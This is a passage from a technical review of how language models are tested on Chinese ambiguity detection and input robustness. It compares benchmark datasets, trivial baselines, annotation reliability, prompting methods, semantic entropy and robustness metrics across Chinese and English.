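Detection is the easiest task to score and also the easiest to pass without understanding anything, since a model that labels every sentence ambiguous will identify all the ambiguous ones. A detection test therefore also needs unambiguous sentences that resemble the ambiguous ones as closely as possible. The phrase about cleaning the room works well for this because it has the same grammar as an ambiguous phrase but only one sensible reading, since a room can't clean a person.

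Repeated translation has the advantage that the tester never mentions ambiguity, so the prompt doesn't hint at the expected answer. The method fails when the English is ambiguous in the same way as the Chinese. For example, a model could translate 小型宠物商店 as "small pet shop" a hundred times without revealing which reading it used.

### Where the sentences and labels come from

Three Chinese datasets contain ambiguous sentences for this kind of test. The oldest, *CHAmbi* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2024), uses the inference task. Each item pairs a sentence with a claim and is labelled by whether the claim is true, false or undecided given the sentence. An item counts as ambiguous if two or three of these labels fit.

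To find such items, Zhang and colleagues trained a model on an existing Chinese inference dataset and picked out the 26,359 pairs on which its confidence fluctuated most during training. ChatGPT then wrote 36,431 similar pairs, and automatic filters cut these to 4,632. Another 388 ambiguous sentences came from sources such as a quiz website and a 1985 linguistics paper. Two annotators labelled each item and then went over the labels with a third person. Only 824 of the 4,991 pairs in the finished dataset are ambiguous, so fluctuating confidence was a poor guide to ambiguity.

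Wu and colleagues collected about 900 ambiguous sentences from their own writing, everyday speech, web searches and AI-generated text. Native speakers listed the readings of each sentence and wrote two unambiguous versions of it. Most of the sentences include a little context, such as who is speaking, unlike the bare phrases above. The table gives an example and a count for each of the nine subtypes, and the counts add up to 902.

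| Subtype | Number | Example of the two readings |
|---|---|---|
| Word with related senses | 152 | 算账: settle the bill, or get even with somebody |
| Unrelated words written alike | 27 | 杜鹃: a cuckoo, or an azalea |
| Word class | 39 | 没有锁: the door has no lock, or nobody locked it |
| Phrase structure | 261 | 组织人员: organise the staff, or the staff who organise |
| Grammar and meaning together | 66 | "I hate that she can't tolerate my harshness", or "I hate her harshness and intolerance towards me" |
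| Speech act | 101 | "Can you close the window?": a question, or a request |
| Implied meaning | 82 | "You really understand me": sincere, or sarcastic |
| Who is meant | 51 | 开刀的是他父亲: his father had the operation, or performed it |
| Social convention | 123 | 老实, from a matchmaker: well-behaved, or dull |

The third dataset is CHA-Gen, which Mo and colleagues built on the theory of potential ambiguity. It contains 2,414 ambiguous and 3,298 unambiguous sentences in 18 grammatical structures. Language models wrote new sentences to fit each structure, starting from a few examples that people had made or collected. A grammar program then discarded sentences that did not fit and provisionally marked which were ambiguous. DeepSeek-R1 then classified each sentence as ambiguous or unambiguous, using its structure and an explanation of why that structure can be ambiguous. Finally, two people reviewed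 the sentences it had marked as ambiguous.

CHA-Gen covers only grammatical ambiguity, and its sentences average seven characters, compared with 19 in CHAmbi. Speech acts and sarcasm, which depend on the speaker's intention, appear only in Wu and colleagues' dataset.

### Detection scores and simple baselines

Whether an accuracy of 55% or 60% is a partial success depends on what a program could score without reading the sentences. In CHA-Gen, 3,298 of 5,712 sentences are unambiguous, so a program that always answered "unambiguous" would be right 57.7% of the time. Mo and colleagues also tested models on 893 ambiguous and 1,784 unambiguous sentences from CHAmbi, where the same program would be right 66.6% of the time.

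Accuracy alone rewards this kind of program, so the studies also report Macro-F1. For each label, F1 combines precision (how many of the sentences given that label deserve it) with recall (how many of the sentences that deserve the label receive it):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "ambiguous" and "unambiguous". A program that never uses one label scores zero for it, which lowers the average. In the table, tossing a coin for each sentence gives a higher Macro-F1 than always answering "unambiguous". The best scores come from direct prompts, which ask only for a "yes" or "no".

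| | CHA-Gen | CHAmbi sentences | Wu and colleagues' sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, always "unambiguous" | 57.7% | 66.6% | about 67% |
| Best model's accuracy | 62.7% | 63.6% | 65.6% |
| Macro-F1, always "unambiguous" | 37 | 40 | about 40 |
| Macro-F1, coin toss | 50 | 49 | about 48 |
| Best model's Macro-F1 | 59 | 48 | 63 |

Mo and colleagues tested twelve models from the Gemma 3, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families, with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. Only two beat the constant answer on CHA-Gen, and none did on CHAmbi. One of the two, Qwen2.5-3B, reached 58.3% accuracy with a Macro-F1 of 39, which means it answered "unambiguous" nearly every time. Gemma3-4B answered "ambiguous" to nearly everything, so its accuracy of 42.5% is almost exactly the share of ambiguous sentences.

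That leaves Qwen2.5-14B, which scored 62.7%. Even this score may not reflect an understanding of individual sentences, because some of CHA-Gen's structures are mostly ambiguous and others are mostly not. For instance, 95% of sentences with a verb, a quantity and a noun are unambiguous. A program that recognised the 18 structures and gave each sentence the more common label for its structure would score 65.8%, more than any of the twelve models. Users of CHA-Gen could remove this shortcut by balancing the labels within each structure.

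The comparison task has a simpler baseline of 50%, because Mo and colleagues showed each pair in both orders, so guessing or always choosing the same position gets half the answers right. The models scored between 50.6% and 55.8% on CHA-Gen. On CHAmbi they scored between 26.2% and 62.4%, and nine of the twelve were below 50%. The lowest-scoring model must have picked the unambiguous sentence as the more ambiguous one about three times out of four, which is too often to be guessing. One possible reason is that people had added details to make these sentences clear, and the model treated those details as more things to be unsure about.

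In CHAmbi's own tests, some older models also did no better than a program that always gives the same answer. In the detection test, ERNIE-Bot-turbo scored 54.1%, Atom-7B 53.7% and GPT-4 49.3%. Atom-7B's precision, recall and F1 exactly match those of such a program, which would therefore have beaten GPT-4. In the inference task, the models had to give every label that applied to an ambiguous item. Davinci, an early version of GPT-3, did best on items with two labels, getting both right in 33.2% of cases. Always answering "true or undecided" would have been right in 58.5%, because that pair of labels is by far the most common.

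These comparisons don't show that current models cannot detect ambiguity. Of the three studies, only CHAmbi tested closed models, all from 2024 or earlier. The strongest open model tested was DeepSeek-R1, from early 2025.

### Whether people would agree with the labels

A low score can mean that either the model or the label is wrong. CHAmbi provides some evidence on this because three people took each of its tests on 50 randomly chosen items. They agreed with the labels only 63% of the time in the detection test. In the inference task, they chose exactly the dataset's pair of labels 18.4% of the time, less often than GPT-4 (23.1%) or ChatGLM2-6B (26.4%).

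The paper's examples suggest why. One pairs "They are watching a film" with the claim "They are in the cinema". The claim is labelled both true and false, because they may be watching in a cinema or at home. But the sentence about the film has only one meaning and doesn't mention the place. Most people would call the claim undecided, which is what the standard form of the task requires. Zhang and colleagues class such items as "incomplete" ambiguity, and two of the three ambiguous examples they print are of this kind.

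Mo and colleagues' translation test supports this criticism. For each category in CHAmbi, they calculated the share of pairs in which the ambiguous sentence produced more varied translations than its unambiguous partner. That share was lowest for incomplete items, probably because a translator can leave out the same detail as the original.

In CHA-Gen, people saw only the sentences that DeepSeek-R1 had marked as ambiguous, so they could remove false alarms but not find ambiguities it had missed. If a tenth of the 3,298 sentences labelled unambiguous actually had a second reading, a model that read every sentence correctly would score about 94%, because it would be marked wrong for finding those readings. Native speakers could estimate the error rate by checking a few hundred of the 3,298.

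The two reviewers also worked from draft explanations, at least some of which DeepSeek-R1 had supplied. A second reading is much easier to accept once somebody has pointed it out. For example, 保护的是弱者 normally means that somebody protects the weak, but it can also mean that the weak do the protecting. CHA-Gen's label is grammatically defensible, but many readers would never think of the second meaning unprompted. Mo and colleagues note that the degree of ambiguity depends on how common each reading is in ordinary use.

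Jayaweera and Dorr argue in *From Disagreement to Understanding* that disagreement between annotators is often meaningful variation rather than noise, especially when ambiguity causes it. A tester could apply this by asking readers an ordinary question about each sentence, such as "Who is doing the protecting?", and recording how many choose each answer. A sentence on which readers split evenly would count as more ambiguous than one on which a single reader in twenty disagrees. Readers would also not have to judge ambiguity in the abstract, which CHAmbi's volunteers found difficult.

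### Why a small classifier beat every language model

The most surprising result in Wu and colleagues' study is how well a small model detected ambiguity. They trained a Chinese version of RoBERTa, with about 109 million parameters, to separate ambiguous sentences from unambiguous ones, and it reached a reported Macro-F1 of 91.8. DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, reached 62.6 with a direct prompt, and the other language models scored between 36 and 55.

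The figures are not quite comparable. The classifier's 91.8 matches its F1 for ambiguous sentences alone, while its Macro-F1 works out at about 94. The published percentages also imply slightly different test sets, with 434 sentences for the classifier and 419 for the language models. Neither difference is nearly large enough to explain the 30-point gap.

Training is part of the explanation. The classifier learned from many labelled examples what the annotators meant by "ambiguous", including their decision to count polite requests. A language model with a direct prompt lacks this information. Asked about a nurse who says "Can you close the window?", it could reasonably answer that the sentence is a request and not ambiguous.

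However, the classifier may also have learned to recognise rewriting. All the unambiguous sentences in the dataset are versions of ambiguous ones that somebody edited to remove a reading. Such edits tend to make sentences longer and certain words more frequent, such as pronouns that fill a gap or a conjunction that separates two actions. A program could score well by detecting these changes, without comparing meanings. Wu and colleagues made this easier by also giving the classifier information on sentence length, word classes and grammatical structure.

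A second shortcut is possible. Each ambiguous sentence has two near-copies, and Wu and colleagues don't mention keeping the three together when they split the data for training and testing. If an ambiguous sentence was in the training data and its rewritten version was in the test data, the classifier could have compared them. The same problem may affect their best prompting method, which raised DeepSeek-R1's score from 62.6 to 87.0 by retrieving similar labelled sentences and showing them to the model as examples. If the search could find other versions of a test sentence, the most similar result would often be one of them.

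None of this proves that the classifier cheated, but three checks would help to settle the question:

- keep all versions of a sentence on the same side of the split;
- train a second classifier on length and word classes alone, without the text, and see how much of the score remains;
- test the original classifier on unambiguous sentences that nobody produced by rewriting, such as ordinary sentences from a newspaper.

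If the second classifier scored 80, for example, most of the original result would come from surface clues. CHA-Gen's unambiguous sentences could be used for the third check, at least for grammatical ambiguities.

### Does step-by-step prompting help?

Mo and colleagues conclude that step-by-step prompting, which asks for written reasoning before the answer, significantly improves performance in most cases. In Wu and colleagues' detection test, it lowered the Macro-F1 of six of the eight models:

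| Model | Direct prompt | Step by step | Step by step, with worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 45.8 | 34.5 | 52.0 |
| Gemma2-9B | 35.9 | 37.3 | 41.7 |
| Gemma2-27B | 43.1 | 36.3 | 44.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 50.2 | 46.9 | 47.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.7 | 42.2 | 52.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 54.8 | 44.2 | 55.7 |
| Qwen3-235B, with reasoning | 43.1 | 53.3 | 59.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1, with reasoning | 62.6 | 55.2 | 65.2 |

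The choice of models does not fully explain the conflict, because both studies include Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. The prompts are also similar in asking for analysis followed by a verdict, but Wu and colleagues give more detailed steps, telling the model to analyse the structure and then identify possible points of ambiguity. A model told to look for such points will probably find some, even in a clear sentence.

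The data differ more. A seven-character phrase from CHA-Gen gives a model little text in which to find a second meaning. Wu and colleagues' sentences include speakers, situations and hints, so a model that reasons at length has far more material from which to build a far-fetched reading, a behaviour they describe as overthinking.

In Mo and colleagues' detection test, many of the models gave the same answer almost every time when prompted directly. With step-by-step prompting, the answers were more evenly balanced, and Macro-F1 rose for most models while their accuracy fell. Much of the gain could come from the better balance, because on CHA-Gen always answering "ambiguous" gives a Macro-F1 of 30, while tossing a coin gives 50. A model that moves from the first to the second gains 20 points without getting any better at detecting ambiguity.

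Wu and colleagues' results fit this explanation reasonably well. All four models that started above 50 got worse. The two that improved started at 36 and 43, though two others that started below 50 also got worse.

Mo and colleagues' comparison task gives better evidence that reasoning helps, because its two answers are equally common and a model can't score higher just by balancing its answers. With reasoning, accuracy and Macro-F1 moved together and mostly improved. Reasoning may therefore help a model decide which of two sentences is more ambiguous without helping it decide whether a single sentence is ambiguous enough to be labelled so. Worked examples show the model where the annotators set that threshold. When Wu and colleagues added three of them to the step-by-step prompt, six of their eight models scored higher than with the direct prompt.

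"Direct" also means different things in the two studies. Mo and colleagues compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the model's first word, so the model had no chance to reason. In Wu and colleagues' study, DeepSeek-R1 and the largest Qwen3 model reasoned before answering regardless of the prompt, so the step-by-step prompt added instructions to reasoning they were already doing.

The two studies do not show that step-by-step prompting generally helps or harms performance. Testers comparing prompts should report the share of "ambiguous" answers next to each score, so that readers can see whether a prompt improved the model's judgments or only changed how often it answered "ambiguous".

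### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Under yes-or-no scoring, a model also gets credit for finding an ambiguity that isn't there. Mo and colleagues found three common faults in Qwen3-32B's written reasoning.

The model's most typical error was to overlook the second reading. It interpreted 照顾花园的园丁 only as "the gardener who tends the garden", although it can also mean "take care of the garden's gardener". In other cases, it identified both readings and then discarded one. For 全部损坏的机器设备, it identified "all the damaged machinery" and "completely damaged machinery", treated the first as more natural, and answered that the phrase was unambiguous.

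The third fault was putting the ambiguity in the wrong place. 喜欢的是小明 can mean that somebody likes Xiaoming or that Xiaoming is the one who likes something. The model correctly chose it as the more ambiguous of two sentences, but its explanation was that the person who likes Xiaoming might be "I", "he" or "everyone", which left out the reading in which Xiaoming does the liking.

Wu and colleagues found the same fault when they had a model generate clarifying questions for the user. One sentence left open who had cried, but the model's question was about why the person cried. The user's answer would not have shown which reading was right. For an assistant that talks to customers, it is probably better to score the clarifying question than a "yes" or "no", because the question shows whether the model has identified the ambiguity the user needs to resolve.

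Asking for a list of readings should also expose these faults, but the answers are hard to score. Wu and colleagues used strong language models to count how many of the listed meanings matched those in the answer key. DeepSeek-R1 did best with a direct prompt, with an F1 of 55.5. Telling the models that the sentence was ambiguous changed their scores by no more than 2.6 points. None of the eight models matched the whole answer key for any sentence, with or without this hint, which is suspicious because the printed examples have only two readings each. The key may have contained more than two readings for some sentences, or the matching may have been too strict.

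### Measuring uncertainty through repeated translation

Semantic entropy turns the variety in a set of translations into a number. The tester groups translations that have the same meaning, however they are worded, and then calculates

Ent = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of translations in group i. This is the entropy formula used earlier for Chinese characters, applied to meanings instead of symbols. With natural logarithms, ten translations of 保护主人的猫 might give these results:

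| Protecting cat | Protected cat | Mistranslation | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 3 | 0 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 7 | 2 | 1 | 0.80 |

In the second row, for example, the entropy is −(0.7 × ln 0.7 + 0.3 × ln 0.3) = 0.25 + 0.36 = 0.61. In the last row, a single mistranslation, such as "protect the cat's owner", raises the entropy above that of an even split between the two correct readings, because the measure counts different meanings whether or not the Chinese supports them. A poor translator could therefore appear very sensitive to ambiguity.

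The entropy scores depend on how the translations are grouped. Mo and colleagues found that existing programs for comparing sentences missed fine distinctions, such as that between "fully enclosed space" and "all enclosed space". They had GPT-4.1 judge 200,000 pairs of translations, then trained a smaller model on its judgements to compare the rest. Any systematic mistake by GPT-4.1 would carry over into the entropy scores.

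They sampled 50 translations per sentence from eleven Qwen models. Some were base models, trained only to continue text. The others had also been instruction-tuned, which means trained further to carry out requests. The table gives average entropies on CHA-Gen for the five models tested in both forms.

| Model | Base, ambiguous | Base, unambiguous | Tuned, ambiguous | Tuned, unambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
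| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.61 | 1.31 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.55 | 1.30 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.23 | 0.99 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.32 | 1.07 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.20 | 0.98 | 0.31 | 0.24 |

In every case, the models' translations of ambiguous sentences varied more than their translations of unambiguous ones. Their behaviour therefore reflects ambiguity to some extent, even though most models of this size did no better than chance when asked about it directly. But the difference is small compared with the variety in the translations of unambiguous sentences, some of which must come from mistakes or grouping errors. The difference appears in averages over thousands of sentences and would not reliably show whether a particular sentence is ambiguous.

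Instruction tuning shrinks the entropy gap between ambiguous and unambiguous sentences from 0.21–0.30 to 0.06–0.10, and Mo and colleagues conclude from this that tuning makes models overconfident. But tuning reduces the entropy of all sentences, so the absolute gap would shrink even if the models remained just as sensitive to ambiguity. Ambiguous sentences had 19–24% more entropy than unambiguous ones in the base models and 16–33% more in the tuned models. This relative gap grew after tuning in four of the five models.

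However, other evidence supports their conclusion. When they compared sentences pair by pair, the ambiguous one had the higher entropy more often in base models than in tuned ones. This is probably because a tuned model often gives the same meaning 50 times for both sentences, so neither has the higher entropy.

This commitment can be complete, as with the phrase about the cat. The base version of Qwen3-8B translated it as the protecting cat in 36% of cases and the protected cat in 46%. After tuning, it produced the protecting cat every time, while the tuned version of Qwen3-14B always produced the protected cat. A user of either tuned model would get a confident translation with no hint that the other model always gives the opposite one.

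### People and models on words with two meanings

*Context and POS in Action* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compares how well people and language models use context to identify a word's intended meaning. The study uses 64 Chinese homonyms, words with more than one meaning, and eight pairs of sentences for each. For example, 粉丝 can mean "vermicelli" or "fans". In one pair, experts are surprised by "excited 粉丝" in the first sentence and by "expired 粉丝" in the second. The task is to rate from 1 to 7 how similar the word's meanings are in the two sentences.

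To score a model, Xie and colleagues compared the total probability it assigned to ratings 5 to 7 with the total for 1 to 3. If the word had the same meaning in both sentences, the model was right when the high ratings were more probable. Guessing gives about 50%. The human participants averaged 86.9%, and the best model, the base version of Qwen3-8B, scored 68.9%.

The human average is slightly inflated because it leaves out five participants who scored below 70%. Even if those five had only been guessing, the average for all 60 would still be about 84%. The more serious limitation is that none of the models had more than eight billion parameters, so the result does not show how people compare with today's best systems.

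Models with similar total scores can also behave very differently. The base version of Qwen3-4B scored 68.0%, almost the same as the 8B version. But when the two sentences in a pair had different contexts, the 4B model did much better if the word's meaning was the same, and the 8B model did much better if it was different. Each model seems to have favoured one end of the scale.

The tuned versions of both models were even more extreme, with the same most probable rating for all 512 pairs. The evidence that instruction tuning suppresses distinctions between meanings is mixed, however. These uniform ratings support the idea, but Qwen2.5-7B's ratings correlated better with people's after tuning (0.46) than before (0.38). Xie and colleagues also warn that next-token probabilities may be a poor way to test tuned models, which might have given different ratings in a written answer.

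Another comparison with people, *Do large language models resolve semantic ambiguities in the same way*, looked at word boundaries. It used three-character strings whose middle character can form a word with either neighbour, depending on the context. For example, 从小学 means "study since childhood" when divided as 从小 + 学, and "from primary school" when divided as 从 + 小学. The models did worse than people, but the relative frequency of the competing words affected both similarly.

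People scored 87% on homonyms but only 63% on CHAmbi's detection test, probably because the tests require different skills. Readers are good at finding the meaning that fits a context, but they do it so automatically that they often don't notice the alternatives. A model that misses a second reading may therefore be behaving much as a person would, but a shopping assistant still has to notice that reading before it sends back the phone.

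## Scoring robustness and comparing Chinese with English

The two Chinese studies of option order seemed to conflict because one compared total accuracy and the other counted changed answers. Other scores can conflict in the same way, even when calculated from identical results.

### Five scores for the same answers

Suppose two models answer three versions of each of 100 four-option questions: the original, one with a homophone error and one reworded. This table gives invented results.

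| Result across the three versions | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| All three right | 70 | 40 |
| Original right, one changed version wrong | 16 | 16 |
| Original right, both changed versions wrong | 4 | 4 |
| Original wrong, one changed version right | 0 | 4 |
| All wrong, with the same wrong answer | 2 | 35 |
| All wrong, with different wrong answers | 8 | 1 |

Model A's accuracy falls from 90% on the clean versions to an average of 78% on the changed ones, while Model B's falls from 60% to 50%. Model B looks more robust on two of the five usual scores, and Model A on the other three.

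| Score | Formula | Model A | Model B | More robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute drop | clean accuracy − changed accuracy | 12 points | 10 points | B |
| Relative drop | absolute drop / clean accuracy | 13.3% | 16.7% | A |
| Consistency | questions with the same answer in every version / all questions | 72% | 75% | B |
| Worst-case accuracy | questions right in every version / all questions | 70% | 40% | A |
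| Attack success rate | originally right questions that at least one change turns wrong / originally right questions | 22.2% | 33.3% | A |

The absolute drop favours weak models because their accuracy has less room to fall. The relative drop allows for this, but it becomes meaningless when a model's clean accuracy is close to chance. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, fed models the same text cut into different tokens. On one four-option test, Qwen3-4B scored 25.9% with the normal tokens because it often failed to follow the instructions. Its relative drop was −26.9%, as if the unusual tokens had helped. Testers should therefore calculate relative drops only for models that reach a minimum clean accuracy.

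It also helps to check which score a study divides by. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula as 1 − original/changed, which would turn a fall from 80% to 60% into −33% instead of 25%. This is probably a misprint, since higher values in the paper are meant to indicate greater sensitivity.

A model can score high on consistency by repeating the same wrong answer. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, gave 34 models about 53,000 English questions in six wordings each. Four of the weakest models had identical accuracy to one another on all six benchmarks, between 22% and 27%. This would happen if they all chose the same option every time, which would also make them perfectly consistent.

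Consistency and worst-case accuracy also depend on the number of versions. If a model had an independent 97% chance of getting each version right, it would get every version right for 91% of questions with three versions each, but for only 48% of questions with 24. These scores therefore can't be compared between tests that use different numbers of versions.

The attack success rate depends on what the tester counts as an attempt. The table treats each question as one attempt, which succeeds if either change works. Counting each change separately would lower the rates to 13.3% and 20%. Dividing by all 100 questions, instead of only those the model got right before the changes, would give both models 20%.

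*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) reports that two robustness scores disagree for CodeGen, an older family of models that write computer code. The worst-case score rose from 0.174 for the version with 2 billion parameters to 0.217 for the version with 16 billion, which suggests that the larger model is more robust. But the relative drop also rose, from 27.9% to 35.9%, which suggests that the larger model is less robust.

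The safest practice is to publish accuracy on the clean and changed inputs, along with how many answers went from right to wrong and how many went from wrong to right. Readers can then work out most other scores.

### Correcting for invalid items

All of these scores except consistency rely on the original answer key, so invalid items affect them. If native readers have established how many changed items are invalid, the tester can remove their effect:

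accuracy on valid items = (accuracy on all changed items − q × m) / (1 − q)

Here q is the share of changed items that are invalid, and m is the share of those invalid items on which the model's answer matches the old key.

Suppose a model's accuracy is 80% on the original items and 68% on the changed items. Readers find that the original answer is no longer correct for 10% of the changed items, and the model still gives that answer on 20% of these invalid items. They contribute 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02 to the total, so accuracy on the valid items is (0.68 − 0.02) / 0.90 = 73.3%. The drop in accuracy is therefore 6.7 points rather than 12.

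This assumes that clean accuracy on the valid items is also 80%. If readers have checked every item, the tester can avoid this assumption by discarding the invalid items and their originals, then recalculating both accuracies.

If readers have checked only a sample, the correction is less certain. When they find 10 invalid items among 100, the 95% confidence interval for the true share is about 5.5% to 17.4%. The corrected drop could then be between about 2 and 9 points, even if all the other figures were exact. Finding 100 among 1,000 would narrow the range for the drop to between 5.5 and 7.7 points.

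Invalid items also distort comparisons between models, because they lower strong models' scores more. With the same 10% and 20% as above, a model with a clean accuracy of 90% would lose 0.10 × (0.90 − 0.20), or 7 points, to invalid items alone. A model with a clean accuracy of 40% would lose 2 points.

### Equal edit counts are not equal doses

A comparison between languages also needs changes of similar strength. Even within Chinese, the strength of a one-character change varies with sentence length. The sentences in Mo and colleagues' CHA-Gen average 7.4 characters, so replacing one character alters about 14% of the text. In CHAmbi, where the average is 19, it alters about 5%.

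The difference between languages is larger. The table compares a typing error in 我明天坐火车去北京 with one in its English translation, "I'm taking the train to Beijing tomorrow". In the Chinese sentence, the writer typed 做 ("do") instead of 坐 ("take" a train), which is also pronounced zuò.

| Way of counting | Chinese: 坐 → 做 | English: "train" → "traim" |
|---|---|---|
| By character | 1 of 9 (11%) | 1 of 40, with spaces (2.5%) |
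| By word | 1 of 6 (17%) | 1 of 7 (14%) |
| By token | Depends on the model | Depends on the model |
| By readers' recovery of the meaning | Nearly all should recover it | Nearly all should recover it |

Setting the number of errors by word count makes tests in Chinese and English more comparable. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) does this in 12 languages, with typing errors equal in number to 10%, 40% or 70% of the words. But one wrong character replaces half of 火车 ("train"), while one wrong letter changes only an eighth of "tomorrow".

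Zhao and colleagues based their simulated typing errors on each language's keyboard layout, and left out Chinese because people usually type it through pinyin. They suggest that a Chinese version could imitate typos in the pinyin or wrong choices from the character list.

Counting by token has a different problem, which is that readers can't see tokens. When Ghosh and Jyothi split text into random alternative tokens without changing any characters, Gemma 3 12B lost 9.9% of its average accuracy across 27 languages, Qwen3-8B lost 11.4% and Llama-3.1-8B lost 23.8%. Most of the loss remained when the number of tokens stayed nearly the same. Token counts may therefore help to explain why a model failed, but the same edit would have a different strength for models with different tokenizers.

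In a task of matching sentences with their translations, they also found that splitting the text into single characters instead of the usual tokens did less harm in Chinese, Japanese and Korean than in the major European languages. This is probably because tokens in those three languages are already short.

Even within one language, the same percentage can describe very different amounts of change. In *Are Large Language Models Really Robust to Word-Level Perturbations?*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2023) altered 10%, 20% or 33% of an English sentence. In their 33% example, misspelling damages six of the eight words and turns "meaning" into "cmemaningc", while synonym replacement changes only one word. At the 33% level, the rated helpfulness of Llama2-chat-70B's answers fell by 21.5% with misspellings, 2.7% with synonyms and 1.9% with swapped words.

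The best way to compare typing errors in Chinese and English is by how many readers can still recover the meaning. The tester shows each altered sentence to native readers who have not seen the original and asks them to write down what the writer meant. If 95% of readers can recover the meaning in both languages, the Chinese and English errors are about equally strong to readers.

This takes more work than counting edits. It also differs from Zhao and colleagues' approach of asking whether an error looks natural, because a natural-looking error can still obscure the meaning.

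### A fair comparison of Chinese and English

In HellaSwag-Pro, nearly all models lost less accuracy in Chinese than in English, but the two languages had different questions. A fair comparison needs parallel items, and could work like this:

1. Write half the questions in Chinese and half in English, then translate each half into the other language. This prevents one language from having only translated questions.
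2. Have bilingual readers confirm that each pair has the same single answer and is about equally clear.
3. Use changes that exist in both languages, such as rewording, a new option order, irrelevant text and typing errors. Report homophone characters and script changes separately, because English has no real equivalent.
4. Match the typing errors by readers' recovery, and include at least two strengths.
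5. Have native readers validate the changed items under the same rule in both languages. If one version fails, remove the pair.
6. Run each model several times on the originals, to see how much its score varies without any change.

The comparison is then between the two drops, not between the accuracies on the changed items:

difference = (clean Chinese − changed Chinese) − (clean English − changed English)

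If a model's score falls from 80% to 68% in Chinese and from 85% to 78% in English, the drop is 12 − 7 = 5 points larger in Chinese. But suppose the tester skipped the fifth step, and 10% of the changed Chinese items and 4% of the English ones were invalid. If the model matched the old key on 20% of the invalid items in each language, the corrected drops would be 6.7 and 4.6 points, so invalid items would account for more than half of the apparent difference between the languages.

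Such a test also has to be fairly large. If 20% of the Chinese answers and 15% of the English ones changed between right and wrong, a test with 500 pairs would have a margin of error of about 5 points, as large as the uncorrected difference. With 2,000 pairs, the margin would be about 2.5 points.

Even a reliable difference between the Chinese and English results would reflect the model rather than the languages. A model trained mostly on English may lose more accuracy in Chinese because it was trained on less Chinese text, so the tester should include models with different training. The tester should also report relative drops alongside absolute ones, since accuracy can fall by fewer points in a language where the model's clean accuracy is lower.

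### Does robustness follow performance?

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues come close to the view that robustness simply rises with accuracy, which would leave little need to measure it separately. They gave nine open models 100 questions from each of six English datasets, under 24 combinations of settings. The settings were the wording of the prompt, the number of worked examples, random characters in the text, and the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. They counted a model as robust on a question only if all 24 answers agreed.

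On film reviews, where accuracy was between 95% and 97%, the models were robust on 81% to 94% of questions. Across all models and datasets, accuracy explained 92.4% of the variance in robustness.

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues also found that the models did far better than a random baseline. But this baseline is too easy to beat because it treats the 24 answers to a question as independent. A model that always answered the same 80 of 100 questions correctly and always got the other 20 wrong would be consistent on at least 80 questions, while the baseline would predict consistency on fewer than one.

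The overall correlation between accuracy and robustness also reflects differences between tasks more than differences between models, because much of the variation in accuracy is between easy datasets and hard ones. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b were only about one point apart in accuracy, but the larger model was robust on 78% of questions and the smaller on 56%.

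Other results weaken the link further. In Lunardi and colleagues' study, accuracy and consistency rose together among models with more than 15 billion parameters (a correlation of 0.79), but among smaller models the more accurate ones were less consistent (−0.51). Ghosh and Jyothi found that Qwen3 became more robust as it grew from 4 to 14 billion parameters, with its relative drop shrinking from 21.1% to 16.2%, although its accuracy on multilingual arithmetic stayed between 44% and 46%.

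High accuracy does not protect against severe changes either, since toneless pinyin caused large losses on easy Chinese questions. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues limit their conclusion to light changes that keep the meaning. The conclusion is plausible for such changes, but it does not justify skipping robustness tests for Chinese.

### Are larger models more robust?

Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, conclude that larger models are not reliably more robust. They had a language model replace words with synonyms in three English tests, and gave the original and altered tests to 23 models. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, larger models lost more points, with a correlation of 0.84 between size and loss. On SQuAD, where a model finds answers in a passage, and AMEGA, which has open-ended clinical questions, larger models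 lost fewer points, with correlations of −0.47 and −0.67.

The MMLU result depends heavily on the use of absolute drops. A model that scores close to the 25% expected from guessing can hardly lose anything. Dividing each model's drop by its accuracy above 25% gives a different picture:

| Model | Clean accuracy | Points lost | Share of above-chance accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 57.2% | 5.7 | 18% |
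| Gemma 3 12B | 71.2% | 8.7 | 19% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.5% | 9.5 | 18% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 58.0% | 7.0 | 21% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 8.1 | 21% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.4% | 9.3 | 17% |
| Qwen3 4B | 66.0% | 9.7 | 24% |
| Qwen3 30B | 77.2% | 8.4 | 16% |
| Qwen3 235B | 85.5% | 9.4 | 16% |

On this measure, size makes almost no difference among these Gemma models, but the largest Llama and Qwen models are more robust than the smallest. The adjustment is rough because it assumes a model guesses whenever it doesn't know the answer. The smallest Gemma model scored only 13.3%, so it must also have failed in some other way.

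Invalid items may also have increased the larger models' losses. In the paper's example, the synonym program changed the answer "Hierarchy of needs", the name of a psychological theory, to "Ladder of necessities". Knowing the theory's name helps less after this change, so such edits lower scores most for the models that knew it.

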